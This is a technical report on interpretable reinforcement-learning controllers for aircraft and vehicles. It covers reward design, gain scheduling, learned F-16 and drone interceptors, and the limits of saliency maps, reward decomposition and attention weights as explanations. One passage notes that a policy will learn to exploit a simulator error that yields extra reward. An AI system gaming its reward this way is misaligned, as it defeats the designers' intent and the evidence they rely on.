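# Interpretable reinforcement learning policies for safety-critical control

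## Learned controllers and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Each action earns a numerical score based on its result, and training adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more common. Engineers now use the method to produce controllers for aircraft, drones and road vehicles. These controllers are usually neural networks, which are long calculations with tens of thousands of coefficients or more, few of which mean anything on their own. Such a network can fly an aircraft well even if its builders cannot say why it moved the rudder. This problem is most pressing in safety-critical control, where a wrong action can wreck the vehicle or kill someone. Some researchers compute explanations of the finished network, while others build controllers that a person can read from the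 start.

### Reinforcement learning on one axis of an aircraft

An aircraft's pitch-rate controller is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Pitch rate is how fast the nose swings up or down, in degrees per second. The controller changes it by moving the elevator, a hinged surface at the tail. Raising the elevator's trailing edge pushes the tail down and the nose up. Many times a second, the controller takes in the measured pitch rate and the rate the pilot has asked for, and sets the elevator's deflection.

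The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. In the pitch example, the state contains the measured and commanded pitch rates, the airspeed, and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The action is an elevator deflection, which can range from −25 to +10 degrees in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), where a learned controller recovers a simulated aircraft from a spin. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action; here it represents the aircraft's physics. A policy maps states to actions, either directly, π(s) = a, or by giving a probability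 for each action, π(a|s).

The policy works in a closed loop. The elevator moves the nose and the new pitch rate becomes the next input, so each action helps determine the policy's later inputs.

The reward is a score for each time step, and it is where the designer's intentions enter. For pitch rate, a designer might write

r = e^(−|q_c − q| / 2) − 0.05 |Δδ|

where q_c is the commanded pitch rate, q the measured one, and Δδ the change in elevator deflection since the last step, in degrees. Perfect tracking with a still elevator scores 1. An error of 2 degrees per second together with a 4-degree jump of the elevator scores 0.37 − 0.20 = 0.17. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the same two ingredients, exponential terms for tracking errors and a penalty for abrupt or extreme control inputs. Its designers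 also had to avoid a trap. In a crosswind an aircraft must point slightly into the wind to stay on its path, so a reward for pointing along the path would have punished correct flying. They scored the direction of travel instead.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in it matter. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1% of its weight if γ is 0.99, and about 61% if γ is 0.999. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 when training a drone to chase other drones, so that it would plan its path further ahead.

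Many training methods use two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a state, which is the expected return from there if the actor stays the same. Suppose that in some state the actor commands slightly more up-elevator than usual. If the rewards that follow exceed the critic's estimate, training shifts the actor's coefficients to make that deflection more likely in similar states, and if they fall short, training makes it less likely. Training also adjusts the critic so that its estimates better match the rewards received. After training, usually only the actor controls the aircraft. The spin-recovery controller's hidden layers have 256 and 128 units, so the connections between them alone have 32,768 coefficients.

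An actor flies badly early in training, so nearly all training happens in simulation. Van Hamersveld and colleagues began with a slow, nearby target and moved to a harder stage each time the interception rate reached 75%. They also varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30% during training, so that the policy would tolerate a real aircraft that differed from the model. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) warns that if a numerical error in the simulator yields extra reward, the policy will learn to exploit it. The drone's simulator did contain an error, which made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The team discovered it only after the flight tests. The policy had still flown successfully, and nothing in its behaviour had revealed the error.

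Control engineers usually split control between a fast inner loop, which controls attitude or steering, and a slower outer loop, which chooses the path or manoeuvre and commands the inner loop. The pitch-rate controller is an inner loop. Learned controllers can keep this division. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) uses one actor to turn a desired angle of attack into a pitch-rate command, and a second to turn that command into a surface deflection. The interceptor drone replaces both loops with one network, which takes in the target's estimated position and the drone's own motion and directly sets throttle, elevator, aileron and rudder.

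### Gain scheduling, the conventional alternative

The conventional way to control pitch rate starts from a formula short enough to check by hand:

δ = −K (q_c − q)

Here δ is the elevator deflection, negative when the trailing edge goes up, and K is a gain. With K set to 0.8, if the pilot asks for 5 degrees per second and the aircraft is pitching at 2, the elevator goes to −2.4 degrees. Working controllers add a few terms, such as one that builds up while an error persists, but an engineer can still say what each term does.

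No single value of K suits the whole flight envelope. The turning effect of a given deflection grows with the square of airspeed, so an elevator is roughly four times as powerful at 200 metres per second as at 100. A gain of 0.8 at 100 metres per second should therefore fall to about 0.2 at 200. In gain scheduling, engineers design a linear controller for each of many flight conditions and store the gains in a table by speed and altitude, and the flight computer interpolates between them. If the table had entries only at these two speeds, linear interpolation would give a gain of 0.5 at 150 metres per second, where the square law gives 0.36, so designers space the entries closely enough to keep such errors small.

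This structure is common in certified flight control, and much of its appeal is the evidence it makes possible. Linear control theory gives the stability margins at every entry in the table, which measure how much extra gain or delay the loop can absorb before it starts to oscillate. A reviewer can look up the gain for any condition, recompute the margin and ask why a number changed. The theory is less useful between entries and during fast transitions, where engineers rely on simulation and flight tests.

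The interceptor study allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. As a baseline, van Hamersveld and colleagues built a classical autopilot with sixteen hand-tuned gains, steered by two textbook guidance laws. In simulation, its pitch-rate loop reached 90% of a commanded rate in 0.06 seconds, overshot by 26% and settled in about 0.44 seconds. Against hard-manoeuvring targets, the network intercepted 78% of the time, compared with 54% and 62% for the guidance laws. Against fast targets flying straight, the network intercepted 70.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the better guidance law. The network led under most other conditions, but the results may somewhat overstate its advantage, since hand-tuned gains are rarely the best available and the team never flew the classical version.

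### Learned controllers in flight in 2026

Controllers of this general kind now fly full-size fighters. On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, though the agency does not name the training method. The aircraft is one of several standard F-16s that the VENOM programme has converted for testing. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

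The X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has gone further by using live sensor data. Kohler's article for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that during flights in April 2026 an agent used readings from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft to intercept an airborne target. The manufacturer's August announcement, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), reports a total of 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights but gives no count of failed attempts.

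Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes an earlier project on the same aircraft, in which a missile-evasion agent trained for hours on billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points. This training is consistent with reinforcement learning, which Lockheed Martin (2023) named as the method for earlier agents that gave cues to human pilots. In Europe, AI agents have also flown Saab's Gripen E.

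The interceptor drone is smaller, and more has been published about it. Its network takes in 114 numbers, 38 from each of three moments half a second apart, and issues commands 50 times a second. In real flight, it passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and intercepted a moving virtual one in four of eight. Against a real aircraft whose pilot was trying to evade it, the drone succeeded in three of six engagements.

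### Explaining, reading, predicting and proving

People who say that they understand a controller like this may mean any of four things:

- They can explain it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished policy that leaves the policy itself opaque, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most to one elevator command. Its worth depends on its faithfulness, which is how far it matches what the policy actually computes.
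- They can read it. An interpretable policy has a form that a person can follow, like the pitch-rate formula. The test is simulatability: given a state, can the person work out the action?
- They can predict the vehicle. Predictability is an operator's ability to foresee what the aircraft or car will do over the next seconds or minutes.
- They can prove something about it. A proof shows that a stated property holds for every state in a stated set, usually under a mathematical model of the vehicle.

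It is possible to have one of these without the others, as the interceptor drone shows. In simulation and in flight, its network swung the rudder back and forth so hard that the aircraft visibly yawed. The size of the swings grew almost in proportion to the target's apparent distance, and when the team fed the network false distances, the swings changed to match. Anyone who knew this pattern could predict the yawing, but van Hamersveld and colleagues could not explain its purpose.

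The team considered several plausible explanations for the yawing, but their tests supported none of them. The first was that the drone was viewing the target from alternating angles to judge its distance, but the yawing did not change when the team substituted a perfect camera, which removed nearly all error in the position estimate. The second was that the drone was using sideslip as an airbrake, but airspeeds were about the same with and without the oscillation. The third was that the sweeping nose helped the drone find a lost target again, but reacquisition seemed not to depend on the rudder. When a conventional damper controlled the rudder, the interception rate barely fell. The team suspected that the movement raised some term of the reward but could not confirm it. If they had stopped at the first idea, they would have reported a convincing but false post-hoc explanation.

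The pitch-rate formula is an example of the opposite case, a policy that anyone can read but that can still behave unexpectedly. In a simplified model that leaves out most of the aerodynamics, the controller removes a fraction g of the pitch-rate error at each step, where g is the gain multiplied by the power of the elevator. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − g. If g is 0.55 at 100 metres per second, an error of 3 degrees per second shrinks to 1.35, then 0.61, then 0.27. If the airspeed doubles and the gain stays the same, the elevator is four times as powerful and g becomes 2.2. The error then goes from 3 to −3.6, 4.3 and −5.2, growing in magnitude until something stops it. A reader can compute every elevator command from the same one-line policy in both cases and still not foresee the second outcome, because the policy doesn't include how the elevator's power changes with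 airspeed.

Even an engineer with a good model of the aircraft cannot always predict what a readable rule will make it do. For example, a collision-avoidance rule might turn the aircraft right if the other aircraft is left of the nose, and left otherwise. In a head-on encounter, a sensor error of one degree determines which way the aircraft turns, and the next reading may reverse the choice.

Engineers can also prove that a controller has a property without understanding its network. The elevator limits in the spin-recovery study are a modest example. If the software cuts off every command at −25 and +10 degrees, no command beyond those limits can reach the elevator, whatever the network computes. A more useful guarantee is possible if engineers have proved that a fixed pull-up manoeuvre always clears the ground when it begins above a certain height, which depends on speed and dive angle.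 A switch that starts the pull-up before the aircraft sinks below that height then guarantees clearance, even if nobody understands the network that was flying until that moment. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the aircraft used in the proof, and it does not tell the pilot where the network will fly before the pull-up begins.

Flight tests provide weaker evidence than proof because they sample only some conditions. Kohler mentions that a second set of X-62A flights in April tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. A successful test shows that the rules worked on those flights.

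The literature's terms do not follow these distinctions. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières finds no agreed way to classify the work and deliberately uses "explanation" for both accounts of opaque policies and policies that are transparent by design. Li and van Kampen write that their chain of two actors improves "structural interpretability", meaning that an engineer can tell what each network is for and can inspect the pitch-rate command that passes between them, although the networks remain opaque. Lockheed Martin presents the missile-evasion flights as proof that people can monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The evidence it describes is that the agents behaved in flight much as they had in simulation, which suggests that their behaviour can be predicted but is hardly any evidence that a person can read their policies. From here on, this report uses "interpretable"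 only for a policy whose own form a person can read, and "post-hoc explanation" for an account of a policy that stays opaque. "Explainable" appears only where others use it, including regulators, who define it in their own ways.

### Designers, certifiers and operators

How useful each kind of understanding is depends on who needs it. A designer has to find the cause of a fault and repair it without creating another. The drone's network at first received the time since the start of the engagement as one of its inputs. That number stayed small in training, but the controller ran continuously in flight, even when it had no authority over the aircraft, so the number grew far beyond the training data and the behaviour became erratic. The team removed the input. If the controller had been a written formula, anyone reading it could have noticed a term that grew with elapsed time. Designers have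 days or weeks, they know the system, and they can run experiments like those on the rudder. They need faithfulness above all, because a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair.

A certifier, who did not build the controller, must decide whether the evidence shows that it meets its requirements in every permitted condition. Jagtap lists support for certification among the reasons to want interpretable policies. For example, a reviewer can check a gain table entry by entry. A proof about an opaque network could also support certification if it covers the right property. In either case, the certifier must know the limits of the evidence, and an approval that did not state them would be of little use. The drone's training included target speeds of up to 12 metres per second along each axis, and its interception rate dropped when simulated targets flew at 20 metres per second. At long range,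 some simulated flights ended in loss of control after the distance estimate drifted outside the values seen in training.

The operator, whether a pilot, safety driver or supervisor, has only seconds to decide whether to take over. In a flight reported by Aerospace America, First Lieutenant James Wang sat in the front seat of an F-16 as it banked and dived to evade imaginary missiles, and neither he nor the pilot behind him was at the controls. Someone in that seat has to predict the next few seconds well enough to tell a violent but intended manoeuvre from a failure, and to take over in time. A readable policy helps the operator only if they can use it that quickly.

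Sometimes an operator needs a fact that the policy does not contain. In the interceptor's first engagement with a real target, the detector locked on to a bird or a passing aircraft, which the people on the ground also mistook for the target drone. The network chased it as usual, and even a complete reading of the network would not have shown them that it was following the wrong object.

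## Saliency maps and what they leave out of a control policy

A saliency map shows how strongly each input affects a policy's output at one moment. It is a heat map laid over the picture if the policy reads camera images, or a bar chart with one bar per sensor if it reads sensors. Engineers can compute one for almost any trained network without changing the network, so it is a natural first thing to try on an opaque controller. But it contains little information about which way the controller pushes, how hard, or how the vehicle responds, which a control engineer also needs to know.

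### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest method uses the gradient. Suppose a network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write the saliency at a particular state s₀ as

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, evaluated at s = s₀

Near s₀ the network behaves roughly like the linear formula Q ≈ wᵀs + b, where w holds one derivative for each input. A large derivative means that a small change in that input moves the estimate a lot. For a network that outputs an elevator deflection, engineers differentiate the deflection instead. The derivatives of several outputs form a table called the Jacobian, which gives the method its other name. Displays usually show only the size of each derivative, scaled so that the bars add up to 1.

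Gradient maps of images are often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, put this down to the kind of change a gradient describes: the pixel changes that would move the output most rarely look like anything that could happen in the game. Their perturbation method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how far the network's output moves:

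S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the patch blurred, and π(·) is the list of scores the network gives to the possible actions before turning them into probabilities. Suppose blurring the ball changes three scores from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (1.0, 1.5, −1.0). The saliency of that patch is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives the whole map. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so the patch's saliency would be the same if the blur had raised the first score by 1 and lowered the second by 1.

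Object saliency removes whole objects instead of patches. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Iyer and colleagues locate each object by matching it to a stored picture, paint over it in the background colour, and subtract:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the state without the object. This version keeps a sign. A positive w means that the object raises the expected return of the chosen action, as a pellet might, and a negative w means that it lowers it. The sign does not show whether the object pushes the policy to the left or to the right.

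It is hard to check whether these maps are faithful, because nobody has an independent account of what a trained network computes. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rewrote the Atari 2600 console as a program that supports gradients and whose every step is known, so the right answer is available. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index, and the plain gradient across that step is zero. A naive map would therefore show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. The experiment concerned the console, not a learned policy, but flight software contains similar steps. If a controller switches gains at a fixed altitude, the gradient on either side of that altitude does not reveal the switch.

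Saulières describes a weaker check that doesn't require a known correct map. It randomises a network's layers one after another and recomputes the saliency map each time. If the map hardly changes while the network loses everything it learned, the map was not describing what the network had learned. A map that passes this test depends on the network, but an engineer can still misread it.

### Two controllers with the same map

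A small example shows how much a correct map can leave out. Suppose a vehicle's deviation from its path, x, grows by 10% at each time step unless the controller corrects it:

x(next) = 1.1x + u

Controllers A and B both receive x and a second sensor reading, d, and compute the correction u:

A: u = −0.30x − 0.15d

B: u = −0.05x − 0.025d

The derivatives with respect to x and d have sizes 0.30 and 0.15 for A, and 0.05 and 0.025 for B. After scaling, x gets two thirds of the saliency and d gets one third for both controllers, so their bar charts are identical. When d is zero, controller A multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.30 = 0.8 at each step, and the vehicle returns to its path. Controller B multiplies it by 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05, and the vehicle drifts away. A third controller, C, which is A with both signs reversed, also has the same chart.

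| Controller | Saliency of x and d | Deviation multiplied each step by | Deviation after ten steps, from 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 m |
| B | 2 to 1 | 1.05 | 1.63 m |
| C | 2 to 1 | 1.4 | 28.9 m |

The bars omit the gain because they were scaled, and the sign because they show only sizes. An engineer could keep both by printing the raw derivatives, which for these linear rules are the complete policy. But to tell which vehicle settles, the engineer would also need the factor of 1.1, which belongs to the vehicle and appears nowhere in the controller. With that factor, the deviation shrinks only if the gain on x is between 0.1 and 2.1. If a change of speed raised the factor to 1.4, the deviation under controller A would grow by 10% a step, even though the derivatives would be unchanged. Likewise, the fixed-gain pitch-rate formula has the same derivatives at the airspeed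 where it works and at the one where it diverges.

The reading d gets a third of the saliency even though it is zero and contributes nothing to the correction, because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much the input's present value contributes. A perturbation method that replaced each reading with zero would give all the saliency to x for all three controllers, so its map would still not distinguish the controller that settles from the two that diverge.

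These rules are linear, so their derivatives are the same in every state. A neural network's derivatives change from state to state, so each saliency map describes a single moment of the flight.

### Testing the stories that people draw from maps

Researchers who call an input salient usually go on to say what the policy has learned and why it behaves as it does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) carried out the founding test of this practice in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims, spread across 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

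One of those three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent whose maps suggested that it had memorised positions. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, it repeated its old moves and did not eat the pellet. Other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would count against it. They recommended writing every claim in a fixed form that states which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results.

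They then tested three such claims with ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can edit the game's state. Moving a wall of bricks this way produces a valid game screen, whereas blurring a patch produces a screen that the game could never show. A network's output on such an impossible screen may mean little.

The best-known claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map. Many people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels, in which case a tunnel elsewhere should light up too. When Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, the bright pattern did not follow the tunnel, even if they also reflected the ball and paddle. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the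 tunnel became less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right, so saliency depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. These results remove the evidence that agents aim at tunnels, but they don't show that agents don't, because the test measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball.

The second test, in the maze game Amidar, did measure performance. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in normal play. Across the four interventions, the correlation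 between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the 0.041 correlation is insignificant. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The saliency map correctly identified an input that mattered, but it was almost no help in predicting what would happen when that input changed.

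The third claim, which had looked true to people watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player because the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between object saliency and distance for the five enemies had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.298 to 0.119. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but most of that pattern disappeared when the experimenters set the distances. In a closed loop, the policy's own actions make many quantities change together, so a real pattern in recorded play can have a different cause from the one claimed.

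### From game screens to flight sensors

Some of this difficulty comes from pixels and does not carry over to aircraft. An Atari researcher has to guess that a patch of bright pixels stands for a tunnel, but an engineer looking at an input labelled "airspeed" knows which quantity the bar refers to. The network may still use airspeed for an unexpected purpose.

The saliency of a sensor input depends on the units in which it is recorded. Suppose that increasing airspeed by one metre per second moves the elevator by 0.02 degrees, and that increasing pitch angle by one radian would move it by 0.5 degrees. Pitch then looks 25 times as salient as airspeed. If the engineer records pitch in degrees instead, its derivative falls to about 0.009 and airspeed looks more salient, even though the controller has not changed. To make the derivatives comparable, engineers have to multiply each one by the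 range over which that input normally varies, and the choice of range then affects the ranking.

The problem of impossible inputs remains. The interceptor drone's network takes readings from three successive moments, and changing a speed at only the middle moment can imply a jump that no aircraft could make. Airspeed and angle of attack also depend on each other in steady level flight, because a slower wing must meet the air at a steeper angle to carry the same weight. A map made by varying one while holding the other fixed partly describes how the network behaves in conditions absent from its training.

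Saliency maps may also miss important effects when controls are continuous. One of the untested claims that Atrey and colleagues collected is about a simulated racing car. Masking parts of the image hardly changed the policy's output, but the researchers who made the claim suggested that a small numerical change, such as braking at 0.3 instead of 0, can have large consequences on the track. The two-controller example gives some reason to take this seriously, since a difference of only 0.25 in the gain determines whether the vehicle settles or diverges.

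The testing method transfers well, because flight simulators also let engineers set the state directly. The interceptor's developers did this when they fed the network false distances and watched the rudder. Atrey and colleagues warn, however, that repeated interventions work badly on networks with memory, because the effects of one change carry over into the next.

### What people learn from the maps

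A map could still be useful if it helped people judge or predict a policy. Greydanus and colleagues tested this with 31 students and two Breakout agents that looked almost identical in play. One agent had learned to read "hint pixels" planted at the top of the screen, which gave away an expert's move. The other had random pixels there and had to use the game itself. After watching plain video, 35.5% of the students picked the second agent as the more robust. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. The students had already seen the videos once before they saw the maps, and there was no separate control group, but the improvement makes sense because the flawed agent relied on a single irrelevant region, which a heat map can reveal.

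Iyer and colleagues tested whether object saliency maps help people predict an agent's actions. They showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before a decision, and asked which way she would go. After each clip, half saw three ordinary screenshots and half saw three object saliency maps. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected her to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected her to carry on down towards some pellets. In another, the screenshot group did better. The saliency group saw maps in place of screenshots, so they could no longer see the walls or tell what each object was. The two displays were about equally useful, but the study did not test whether showing both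 would have been better.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a similar limit with image classifiers. Saliency maps helped people learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

The largest of the early studies on learned agents compared saliency with reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into the kinds of reward that make it up:

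Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each term is the return the network expects from one kind of reward, and a display draws one bar per term for each action. Suppose an aircraft must turn left or right. The left turn has bars of +4 for staying near the route and −6 for the risk of conflict with other traffic, which total −2. The right turn has bars of +1 and 0, which total +1. The aircraft turns right, and the bars show that it would have turned left without the traffic. A saliency map might show that the other aircraft's position mattered, but not the expected gain or loss from each turn.

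Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. All of them watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, each a choice of which of four targets to attack. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. Afterwards they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005). Pooling the groups made the effect of each display easier to detect. People who had seen reward bars outscored those who had not (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was marginal (p = 0.086).

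The reward bars also revealed a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, although it rarely hit friendly units. It made these predictions because random exploration during training had sometimes led it to attack them. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Participants guessed the target before each decision, and no display was best throughout. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. Some people with both displays complained of too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. A safety pilot with a few seconds could hardly use such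 a display in flight, though an engineer reviewing a recorded flight might.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested reward bars, which chart an agent's expected rewards, without saliency maps because an earlier experiment had found that the maps added little to people's understanding. Participants judged what different agents valued, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. The bars improved these judgements in both a highway simulation with 127 people and a version of Pac-Man with 159. In the highway study, people who saw the bars were no more confident than those who did not, so their confidence would have been a poor measure of the benefit. The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they come close to stating an agent's priorities.

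Reward decomposition is also more faithful. The agents in both studies choose the action with the highest total, so the bars add up to the numbers that determine the choice. This advantage is weaker for a controller with a separate actor and critic, because the actor chooses the elevator deflection and bars computed from the critic would describe a different network.

### Debugging and tracking training

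Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these findings. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend the maps for exploration, to generate hypotheses that other experiments then test. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, had a Ms. Pac-Man agent that played badly, and its maps showed that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, where they found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. They could confirm this fault from the reward itself, without relying on the map.

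Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency this way more systematically. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of screens, and repeat the measurement throughout training. They call the resulting curves "attention trajectories", where "attention" means a share of saliency, not the attention weights inside some networks. Because the screens stay the same, any change in a curve comes from a change in the network.

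In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained by two methods that learn Q-values from stored experience, and about 20% in agents trained by two actor-critic methods. One of the Q-value methods scored about as well as the actor-critic methods. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-value agents lost nearly all their reward, while the actor-critic agents were barely affected. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is some of the best evidence for saliency maps, because they indicated a weakness that was not apparent from the game scores, and a separate experiment confirmed it.

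Their study of a simulated arm, driven by 26 muscles, is closer to vehicle control. The arm had to press one of four buttons, using vision and its own joint angles and forces. The maps gave more weight to the joints than to vision, which suggested that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. The buttons were significantly more salient for new agents trained with moving buttons, as that explanation predicts. But these agents did the task badly, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the originals, so greater saliency did not mean that they had learned to use what they saw. Moving the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones would test memorisation more directly. The method also needs a person to label the objects in advance. A collision-avoidance controller depends on relations such as distances and velocities, which Beylier and colleagues note are harder to label.

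Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the aircraft could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or hold its heading. The six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. In gradient maps from one sample flight, the saliency of the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed nearby, and the target dominated afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal, without a follow-up experiment to test that interpretation.

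There are several reasons to doubt that reading. The zone's centre was at the same point in every flight, so the derivative with respect to the centre describes a change the network was never trained on. The target was fixed too, so the aircraft's coordinates determine its distance to the target, and a derivative with respect to distance alone describes an aircraft that gets closer to the target without moving. The maps also use the gradient of the highest Q-value, which can be large even when the choice of action is not in question. If the values for left, straight and right are 50, 48 and 45, and a change in some input lowers all three by 20, that input is highly salient but the aircraft still turns left.

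The study involved no human controllers, so it provides no evidence on whether the maps would help them. Its claim about the policy would be easy to test in the same simulator by moving the no-fly zone a few miles to one side and checking whether the aircraft flies around the new position or the old one.

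## Attention weights as explanations of driving and flight decisions

Engineers compute a saliency map by differentiating a finished network or disturbing its inputs. Many newer networks also have an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the input a weight and passes the weighted sum to the next layer. These weights can be displayed like a saliency map, and people treat them as an explanation mainly because the policy uses them to calculate its action.

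### How attention produces a steering command

Suppose a driving network divides the camera image into regions. For each region i it computes a value vᵢ, which encodes what is there, and a score eᵢ, which sets how much the region should count. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then adds up the weighted values:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Later layers turn c into a command. In a working network each value is a long list of numbers, but one number per region is enough to show the difficulty. Let the regions hold a pedestrian, a lane marking and a parked car, with values 2, 2 and −1, and let c be the steering command itself. Two different sets of weights give the same command:

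(0.7 × 2) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.2 × −1) = 1.4

(0.1 × 2) + (0.7 × 2) + (0.2 × −1) = 1.4

An engineer who saw the first map would conclude that the car was steering around the pedestrian. The second map suggests that it was following the lane.

The two sets of weights would still produce different outputs if the scene changed. If the pedestrian walks away and that region's value falls to 0 while the weights stay the same, the first set gives 0 and the second gives 1.2. Weights can therefore carry information about what a command depends on, but they are easy to misread. A region with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0 looks bright on an attention map but contributes nothing. Earlier layers also tend to mix information between regions, so the lane marking's value might be 2 only because a pedestrian is standing next to it.

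### The dispute over attention in language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the case against attention maps using networks that classify text or answer questions about it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of deleting a word.
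2. Moving the weights to other words should also change the output. If it doesn't, the new map is as good an explanation as the old one.
3. In trained networks, neither condition holds reliably.
4. A map of the weights therefore does not show why the network produced its output.

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. These networks had recurrent layers, which pass information between words before the attention step. With a simpler layer that handled each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 for both, which suggests that the low scores were largely due to this mixing of information.

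For the second premise, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and left everything else fixed. In one negative film review, whose attention map highlighted "waste", the median change in output was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, the search found a map that highlighted "was". It also succeeded on a large share of the other texts. The clearest exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to determine the prediction and moving the weights changed it.

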